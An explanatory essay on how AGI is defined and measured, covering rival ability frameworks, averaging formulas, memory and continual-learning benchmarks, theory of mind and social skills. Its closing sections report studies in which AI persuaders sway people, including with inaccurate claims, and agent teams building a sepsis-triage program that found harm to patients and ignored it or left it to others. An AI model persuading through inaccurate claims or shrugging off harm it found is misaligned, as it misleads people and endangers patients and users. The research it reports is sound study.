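The 57% score is now out of date, but nobody seems to have published a newer total. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier that year, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability.

Other measures show how much models have improved. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The original GPT-4 scored 126 on this index, the best model of December 2025 scored 155, and the best of June 2026 scored 162. No score on the index represents AGI, so these figures can't be converted into a percentage of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's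 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that benchmark to their adaptation test, on which GPT-5 scored zero. But the adaptation test is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, and passing it would add only one point to the total.

### DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten faculties, but their list is quite different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties.

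Mathematics and reading are not separate faculties in Burnell and colleagues' scheme, and general knowledge is only part of memory, so the subjects in which GPT-5 did best would count for much less. Attention and metacognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not score separately, make up a fifth of the list of faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point in a hundred, but in this scheme it is a main component of a faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and the network, and they recommend measuring it separately.

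In their procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers have never seen them and cannot have trained a model on the answers, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system may be good at multiple-choice questions but not at the ability they are meant to test. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. They include a margin of error because an AI system can give very different answers to the same task on different attempts.

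The result is a profile with no total score. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and give no results for real ones. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to build better ones. A $200,000 hackathon for designing evaluations accompanied the framework, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026).

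Reporting a profile of scores without a total avoids having to weight each ability, but deciding whether a system is AGI still requires a rule for which profiles qualify. Burnell and colleagues come close to giving one when they say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. However, they do not say which profile would be enough for AGI, and they advise further scrutiny even of a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

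### Adding up the scores

A system that is perfect at nine abilities and has none of the tenth scores 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. They note that a form of amnesia would severely limit such a system if the missing ability were long-term storage, so they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average instead. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, allows much less of this. For GPT-5 it is

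(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The rest of GPT-5's unevenness matters surprisingly little. Without storage, the other nine abilities have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%.

Both averages belong to a family called generalised means. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean with exponent *p* is

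M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. The lower the exponent, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati does not pick one exponent but averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

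coherence = ½ ∫ M(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

Zeros are a problem for this formula, since no one can divide by zero or raise it to a negative power. Fourati therefore replaces every score of zero with 0.000001, or 0.0001%. GPT-5 then gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (The calculation for GPT-5 starts from scores that average 58%. The published 57% gives about 23%.)

The size of the replacement makes a large difference. These are the results for GPT-5's published scores:

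| Value in place of zero | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001%, as in Fourati | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 49% | 48% |

Fourati describes the replacement value as the lowest detectable ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability in whole points out of ten, so the lowest score above zero that they can record is 10%. The last row of the table is therefore the most natural choice under Fourati's description, and it would put GPT-5 at 48%, not 24%.

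The result also depends on how finely one divides the list. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as separate abilities. Merging those two abilities gives GPT-5 four points out of 20 for memory and removes the zero. With nine abilities instead of ten, its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54%. Dividing the list further has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes weighted geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it failed the one-point adaptation test.

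Fourati checks the measure against outside benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores measure different things. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on the same puzzles, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). With Fourati's replacement value, a system with no long-term storage cannot exceed about 38% on the coherence measure, even if it is perfect at everything else. The puzzle score and the coherence score could therefore have stayed close only if GPT-5.5 had also acquired a good long-term memory.

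Still, Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean assumes too much. Which average is best depends on how real tasks combine abilities. The arithmetic mean would be a fair estimate of how much a system could do if every task needed only one ability and each ability was needed equally often. If every task needed all ten, the weakest ability would limit the system on every task. Most tasks are somewhere in between. Understanding a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. Systems can also use one ability to cover for another, as when a model keeps a whole project in working memory because it has no long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Choosing a formula can't settle how often these workarounds succeed, but one could measure it.

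Under a strict reading of the definition, the choice of average doesn't affect which systems qualify, because a system scores 100% only with full marks on every ability, and then every kind of mean is also 100%. The choice does affect claims about how close a system is, such as that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. But the strict reading is hard to accept, because a system that was perfect at everything else but gave false answers to 5% of the SimpleQA questions would not be an AGI. A pass mark below 100% avoids this problem but makes the choice of average matter again. With a pass mark of 95% on the arithmetic mean, a system could fail half of the storage tests and still count as an AGI.

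### Human tests for machines

This arithmetic assumes that each score measures the ability it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity. Evidence that a test measures working memory in people does not establish that it does so in machines.

Asking a person to repeat seven digits read aloud gives some evidence of how much they can hold in mind. A language model has the digits available as text for the whole session, so the task is closer to copying. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text and none for working memory in sounds or images. Reaction times have a similar problem. Some psychologists have explained general intelligence by the speed or efficiency of the brain, which is a good reason to time people, but a company could raise a system's speed score by buying better chips. A high exam grade is good evidence that a student understands the subject, whereas a model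 may have trained on thousands of nearly identical questions.

Tests for people can be short because psychologists know a lot about how human abilities correlate. Someone who solves 20 difficult pattern puzzles will probably also do well at many other kinds of reasoning, so testers don't have to test each one. Whether an AI system's results generalise in the same way depends on whether its abilities correlate too.

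### Do machine abilities go together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between people's results on different mental tests to a common factor, *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for a similar factor in AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. It collects scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so most of the analysis uses four or five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

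Principal component analysis uses the correlations between each pair of benchmarks to find the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This combination is the first component. Among the 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, it accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. The figure is high partly because later models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed that trend, the first component still accounted for 77%.

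Its share also changed over time. With four benchmarks, the results were:

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise to companies all training larger models on more data, and the fall to companies starting to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times to find out what chance alone would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores gave a first component of 64% or more in one shuffle out of 20. High shares are easier to get by chance with only four models, so we can conclude almost nothing from the 64% in the last row. Krakauer acknowledges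 that the last period has too few models for this test, and that no second factor passed it in any group that was large enough.

The fall from the second period to the third is better supported. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Specialisation may explain this fall, but so may the fact that models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks in 2024. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and become mostly noise, which weakens its correlation with other benchmarks.

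Krakauer also reports that most of the benchmarks are negatively correlated once the first component is removed, and takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Much of the negative correlation follows from the method. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the first component, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If one score is above zero, the others are on average below it. With five benchmarks, the average correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not trade-offs exist, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated, such as advanced mathematics and advanced science, are more informative.

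Even a very strong common factor would not show that AI systems have general intelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Correlations depend on differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term storage, and if every model did, the test could not correlate with anything and would drop out of the analysis. The common factor could then account for nearly all of the variation among the models even though they all lacked that ability.

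Machine scores might also rise together without any shared ability behind them. Krakauer notes that models, unlike people, are not independent of one another. Developers build each one to improve on earlier ones, train them on much the same text, and aim at benchmarks they know in advance. In an earlier study, which Krakauer summarises, Ilić and Gignac found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They concluded that "achievement" was a better term than intelligence, because the results looked like acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

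### Answers to the validity problem

Hendrycks and colleagues can say that their definition does not depend on machines having the same mental structure as people. They use pattern puzzles to measure abstract reasoning directly, not to stand in for intelligence as a whole, and they usually treat a good result on a data set as necessary but not sufficient. Testers should rephrase questions, try new, similar ones, and use the best tests available at the time. On this view, a working memory score is only a record of which tasks a system can do.

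The definition concerns what a system can do, which answers the objection that a model repeats digits by different means from a person. But this focus also makes the scores less useful. Calling a system general means expecting it to cope with many tasks that nobody has tested, and past successes alone don't justify that expectation. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark.

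Burnell and colleagues treat construct validity as one of the uncertainties that testers should estimate. Using several kinds of task for each faculty helps, because a trick that works in one format is unlikely to work in all of them. They also allow that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities not on the list. They say researchers still need to show how faculty scores relate to performance in real work.

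One could check whether the scores are valid by giving a range of systems the full set of tests and then a set of long, practical jobs. Valid scores should predict both which systems do best overall and how each one fails. A system with a low planning score should have trouble with jobs that have many steps, and one with a low social cognition score should do badly in a difficult negotiation. If a single number, such as Epoch AI's index, predicted the failures just as well, there would be little reason to divide intelligence into ten abilities.

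## Is personalisation part of general intelligence?

Personalisation is worth only one of the hundred points in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The technology writer Ben Thompson gives far more weight to a related ability, continuous learning, which would include learning about people. He writes that "AGI is AI that learns continuously", a line that Reece (2026) quotes and agrees with.

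"Personalisation" can mean storing facts about a user, such as that she is allergic to peanuts. It can mean following her preferences without being reminded, such as by leaving peanuts out of a recipe. It can also mean learning new skills from working with her, such as how to prepare her firm's accounts, and improving over time. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A customer database stores facts but doesn't act on them, and a temporary worker with a good handover sheet can follow a manager's preferences before learning any new skills.

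### Where personalisation enters a definition

Hendrycks and colleagues put "personalization adherence" under long-term memory storage. They define it as linking rules, preferences or corrections to a particular user, project or role, and applying them consistently and unprompted. In one sample item, a user asks the system to always use the Oxford comma, and to sign formal emails "Best" but emails to a partner "Love". After a week's worth of other experiences, the tester asks for a piece of writing and checks whether the system still follows those instructions. In another, the user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds instead of 155, and later asks for their body mass index.

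These items cover facts and preferences. A system earns a separate point for the task closest to a skill, in which the user teaches it a procedure for cleaning up a data set and later asks for that procedure by name. But the user explains the steps, and none of the storage tests requires a system to work out a skill through practice.

GPT-5 scored zero on all of storage. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that current models are "frozen" after training and start afresh with every session. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) The zero describes the model better than it describes ChatGPT, which had offered a memory feature since 2024. The test rules ban external tools such as internet search but don't specify whether a built-in memory feature is one.

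Burnell and colleagues use a different classification, which puts facts about a user under memory and picking up a skill through practice under learning. It has no separate entry for following preferences. The closest is prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when at the shop. They treat how a system communicates and interacts with people as a propensity, not an ability.

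### The case for including it

A new employee is usually slower than the person they replaced. Six months later, they know which of the manager's deadlines are real, which client prefers a phone call and how to work around the faults in the accounting software. They learned most of this without being told, and no school could have taught it. A system that started out as good as a graduate but never improved would lack the ability to learn on the job, which nearly every person has. This would be a gap in generality rather than just a missing skill, because it would affect the system in every job.

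Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps in GPT-5's profile, but think this one needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed give a more general argument in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. For example, however large a model's training set is, it won't include how one particular office names its files. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument does seem to show that a system must keep taking in new information, but not that it must do so by changing its weights (the numbers set by training),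 since it could also read a note.

### The case against

Following preferences looks more like good service than intelligence. Khoja and Hiscott quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on why memory matters: "People want product features that require us to be able to understand them." A system could be general and treat everyone alike. We expect an examiner to mark every script by the same rules, and a mathematician who ignores all requests to use the Oxford comma is irritating but still intelligent. A company might also switch personalisation off to protect privacy, and it would be odd if that meant its system was no longer an AGI.

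All of these are cases of not doing something, but a definition based on abilities depends on whether a system *can* do it. A tester can largely remove willingness as a factor by telling the system once to follow the user's preferences and then seeing whether it does. The same distinction answers a similar objection to skill learning. A consultant who spends one day at each firm never gets better at any firm's work, but would have if they had stayed.

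### Knowing a preference and acting on it

An assistant that recommends peanuts to an allergic user may have forgotten the allergy, or may remember it and fail to use it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested for these two failures separately. They took 50 invented users and 1,000 of their preferences from PersonaMem-v2, a data set for studying personalisation, and worked each preference into a series of conversations. They then gave 16 systems two tests per preference. The first was a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and the second was a request where the preference mattered, such as asking for a place and packing list for a spring picnic. A system passed the second test only if it took better account of the preference than the same model did with no memory.

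The best models recalled about 99% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but the best figure was 56% for preferences that had only come up in passing, for example in an email about something else that mentioned sneezing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the whole history in view, was the best at acting on the preferences it could recall, but it did so for only about two-thirds of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because an answer that would have suited the user anyway does not win the comparison. Systems were especially poor at acting on preferences related to health and therapy.

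*Leto* (2026), a more recent study of memory systems, found a similar gap using a different set of preferences. An agent followed between 32% and 64% of the preferences in the text it was given, depending on which memory system supplied the text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied how people want an assistant to behave, for example whether it should ask before acting or send reminders. They based four simulated users on characters from American television comedies, and changed the names so that models could not guess the preferences from the shows. Each user had 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. The users never named the setting they wanted. They reacted to what the assistant did, and each of them changed five preferences after something went wrong. Finally the assistant had to choose the right setting for 14 preferences, both at work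 and in private life. These are the averages for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the assistant had | Right setting | Right both at work and in private, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| Retrieval from past sessions (three systems) | 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
| A file of notes | 59% | 14% | 25% |
| The correct preference, supplied at the time | 99% | 99% | 98% |

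Random choices would have got 45% of the settings right, so retrieval was almost useless here. Retrieval systems look for past text that resembles the current message, which tends to bring back what a session was about rather than how the user wanted to be treated. In one case, the search found a reminder the assistant had sent but not the user's objection to it, and the assistant chose to keep sending reminders. Li and colleagues checked a sample of what the models had read before choosing and found a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases with retrieval and in 60 of 111 with the notes.

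The notes helped because the model read all of them, but it also applied them too widely. One user wanted to deal with private matters one task at a time, and most of the models then did the same with the user's work. (The last two columns of the table rest on only 18 pairs and 20 changes, so small differences between the rows mean little.)

The bottom row suggests that the models would mostly follow the user's preferences, but some of their default behaviours persisted. For five settings, including brief answers, only 60% of replies properly followed the preference even when the model had been given it and had chosen correctly. For example, one model chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section with three reasons.

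The main ability the models lacked was noticing, without a prompt, that something they had learned earlier was now relevant. This ability matters even when there is no user to please. An engineer who knows that some steels turn brittle in the cold but doesn't think of it when designing a ship for the Arctic has the same weakness. Preference tests therefore measure something that a general system needs, although pleasing users is not itself part of general intelligence.

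### Learning from experience

Skill learning is harder to test, because a strong model can do well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by comparing each system with itself. The system works through a series of related problems in each of six domains, once with its earlier experience available and once starting afresh every time. In one domain it answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats, and scores more if it needs fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned is now wrong. The measure of learning is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieves:

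gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it added 15 of the 60 points still available. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a gain of 25.4% with its full history in view and 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. GPT-5.4 had gains of 20.1% and 7.8% in the same two conditions.

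Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. It usually did, but Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves them when they seem relevant, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, the same as the full history. The best system clearly improved at forecasting sales and tracking radio signals, but barely improved at poker, epidemiology or maintaining software. These two models date from February and March 2026, and later ones may learn better.

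*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing work for particular people. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one professional role, and the later ones draw on earlier work, including preferences the user revealed. The best system, Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores reflect existing competence as well as learning, since a model that already knew more accountancy would pass more assignments without learning anything. A failure also ends the task, so the later assignments count as failures. Feedback and a second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt might have helped even without the feedback.

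### Are notes and long contexts substitutes for learning?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts and retrieval hide models' lack of a memory that changes with experience, and they suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. Reece disagrees, at least about everyday use. His coding assistant keeps seven megabytes of notes, and he finds the result "almost indistinguishable from learning".

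*Continual Learning Exam* defines learning in a way that allows for both. A system has weights θ and a stored state *s*, which includes its notes, and experience *e* updates one or both:

(θ, *s*) → *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

If the weights are frozen, any lasting learning has to be in *s*. This definition fits Burnell and colleagues' view that testers should judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, not by the mechanism. On this view, notes substitute for learning to the extent that they produce the same improvement.

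So far, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has improved with only its notes, though less than with its full history. But a full history can't keep growing and still fit in a context window. Reece's notes alone come to about 1.75 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read), assuming four characters per token, which is too many for a window of a million. The assistant therefore has to choose what to read, and the retrieval systems in Li and colleagues' experiment failed at that step.

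Even when a user's whole history fits in the context window, a model may not use it well. The conversations in Feng, Ma and Chersoni's experiment averaged only about 30,000 tokens per user, well within every model's window, yet the models often overlooked information in them. *RPMem* (2026) instead compressed past sessions into a learned numerical memory. On a test of personalisation, this memory beat both no history and the full history on each of five models, by 6 to 20 percentage points over whichever did better. A system can therefore benefit from compressing its experience even when it could reread all of it. But the test measured how well models track what users want, so it leaves open whether such a memory would also help a system learn a trade.

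### Which kind belongs in a definition?

Of the different kinds of personalisation, learning new skills from experience has the best claim to being part of general intelligence. Any definition that requires a working long-term memory already covers remembering facts about a user. Following a user's preferences requires noticing when stored information matters, which a general system must be able to do, but it also requires a willingness to oblige, which isn't necessary for generality. Learning on the job matters more because training in advance can't cover every workplace, and a system that can't learn this way will be at a disadvantage in nearly all of them.

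A system can meet the requirement to improve with experience without having a user. One that ran a laboratory alone and did it better every month would qualify. An assistant that never improved would fail, even if it knew everything about its user. The personalisation item in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition comes close to testing knowledge of the user instead of improvement, since it rewards a system for retaining what a user has told it. A better test would give the system a month of related work with little instruction, then compare its results at the end with those of an identical system on its first day.

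## Is social skill part of general intelligence?

An assistant that knows everything about one user may still be unable to help when two users disagree. That takes social intelligence, which *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) divides into six parts. Social perception means picking up signals, such as tension in someone's posture. Social knowledge covers facts about people and the norms they follow, and social memory is the ability to store and recall that knowledge. Social reasoning means drawing inferences from what one sees and knows. Social creativity means imagining how a situation could be different, and some researchers equate it with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Social interaction means engaging with others so that each side keeps adjusting to the other. The first five parts come from a model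 that psychologists developed for people, and the paper adds the sixth.

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished social intelligence, which deals with people, from abstract intelligence, which deals with ideas, and mechanical intelligence, which deals with objects. If these are separate, even the hardest test of abstract reasoning can't replace a test of social skill.

### Where definitions of AGI put social skill

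Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as one of two faculties built from the others. They divide it into social perception, theory of mind and social skills. They list the social skills as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, but note that the last two could be considered harmful in some contexts.

Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate heading for social intelligence. They treat theory of mind as part of on-the-spot reasoning and give it two points out of 100. In their sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy crisps inside and walks to the cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. To earn the two points, a system must at least match human accuracy on two benchmarks, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got both. Other social abilities are scattered across the definition:

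| Part of social intelligence | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reading faces, voices and body language | Recognising facial expressions; quickly picking out the angriest voice |
| Knowledge | Social and cultural knowledge, under memory | Knowing what makes people angry, under common sense |
| Memory | Memory for events | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday |
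| Reasoning and creativity | Theory of mind | Theory of mind |
| Interaction | Cooperation, negotiation, deception, persuasion | Natural spoken conversation |

The two definitions differ most on interaction. Suppose a system reasons extremely well and correctly answers every question about other minds, but gives way in every negotiation and can't persuade a colleague to share a file. It could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Even if it also failed the theory-of-mind tests, it would lose only two points. Burnell and colleagues would probably put it below the human median on social cognition, which by their standard rules out human-level generality.

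Burnell and colleagues are right that this is a gap in generality, because most jobs involve other people. An engineer who can't find out what a client wants may design a bridge that doesn't meet the client's needs. But half of people are below the median on social cognition, and many of them are plainly intelligent. Most of them can still ask for help, keep an agreement and notice when somebody is angry. A system that could do none of these things couldn't do most jobs, however well it reasoned. A definition of AGI should therefore require some social ability, but the pass mark could be well below the median.

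### Do theory-of-mind results survive altered questions?

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new tasks of this kind, to prevent them from relying on memorised answers. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

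Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to standard false-belief tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail them. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 answered the original task correctly but answered the altered one as if the person still held the false belief.

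Researchers then built harder tests. One of them, ExploreToM, searches for belief stories that are difficult for models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on it. Because the stories are chosen for difficulty, these scores show that the models can fail but not how often they would fail in ordinary conversation.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cope better with altered questions. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report this in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new tasks based on Ullman's principles because models may have trained on his published examples. They attribute the improvement to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Reliability is what matters for a definition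 based on abilities, so Ullman's objection is weaker against these models than it was against GPT-3.5.

A model can also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested the two abilities separately. In the Pringles example, one question would be whether Mary knows about the mould, and another would be whether she will pay for the can or complain. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the first kind of question correctly but only 28.9% of the second. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake, presumably by predicting that people would act on facts they didn't know. Reminding it of the person's mental state raised its score on the second kind to 63.2%. This resembles the assistants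 that remembered a user's preferences but didn't act on them. The paper tested only three fairly small models, so the size of the gap may be very different in leading systems.

How a model passes these tests affects what the result shows about its social skill. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a group of components in the model Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation, such as a person's belief, differs from the current state of the world. The same components were active in tasks about photographs that no longer matched the scene, which don't involve beliefs. The paper leaves open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. Spotting mismatches is a legitimate way to answer a false-belief question, but it wouldn't help much in working out what somebody wants.

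All of these tests use questions about characters in a story. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cautions that a system may answer such questions correctly ("literal" theory of mind) without adapting to the people it is dealing with ("functional" theory of mind).

### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did test systems on real people. In their first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A third experiment repeated the test with professional canvassers. The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, which was further than any group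 of humans managed:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

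In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

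Speed doesn't fully explain the AI's persuasiveness. Even with the limits, it equalled debaters among the best in the world and was about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public. AI is therefore at or above expert level at persuasion by text, one of the four social skills that Burnell and colleagues list.

This is weaker evidence that AI understands people. The researchers told the systems to persuade by providing information, which depends on knowledge and fluent writing and may require little insight into the other person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) separates persuasion from this kind of insight in its title. "Planning" theory of mind means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to decide how to change them. One of the paper's experiments provides evidence that humans can do this.

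Success at persuasion also does not imply success at negotiation, where the other side has its own aims and can refuse a deal. The conversations were between strangers and typically lasted 14 minutes, so they provide little evidence about keeping someone's trust over months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

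### Is cooperation an ability or a tendency?

The persuaders had instructions to persuade. Cooperation is harder to assess, because a system may be able to cooperate and yet not do it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same Claude model and given the same tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

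The teams' programs missed more cases of sepsis than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

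Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it if they did. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

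The agents could check the program, since the same models did so more often when working alone. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system and authority to change anyone's code helped in most cases. Combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy, while group chats and mutual reviews were much less reliable. These results suggest that the agents mostly lacked the tendency to take responsibility, which Burnell and colleagues would class as a propensity rather than an ability.

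However, part of being a good colleague is noticing a job that nobody has been given. If an agent checks the whole program only when told to, it may lack the ability to realise that the check is needed. In the transcripts, some teams never tested the finished program, which could be a failure to notice. Others found the harm and then ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent, which is harder to blame on a lack of ability.

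The study included no human teams, so it doesn't show that AI agents cooperate worse than people. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help when other bystanders are present. The agents may also have had good reason to keep to their own part of the work, since rewriting other people's code uninvited can do damage. The fault may even lie in how the manager divided the work rather than in any one programmer, which fits the complaint that definitions of AGI treat intelligence as a property of individuals.

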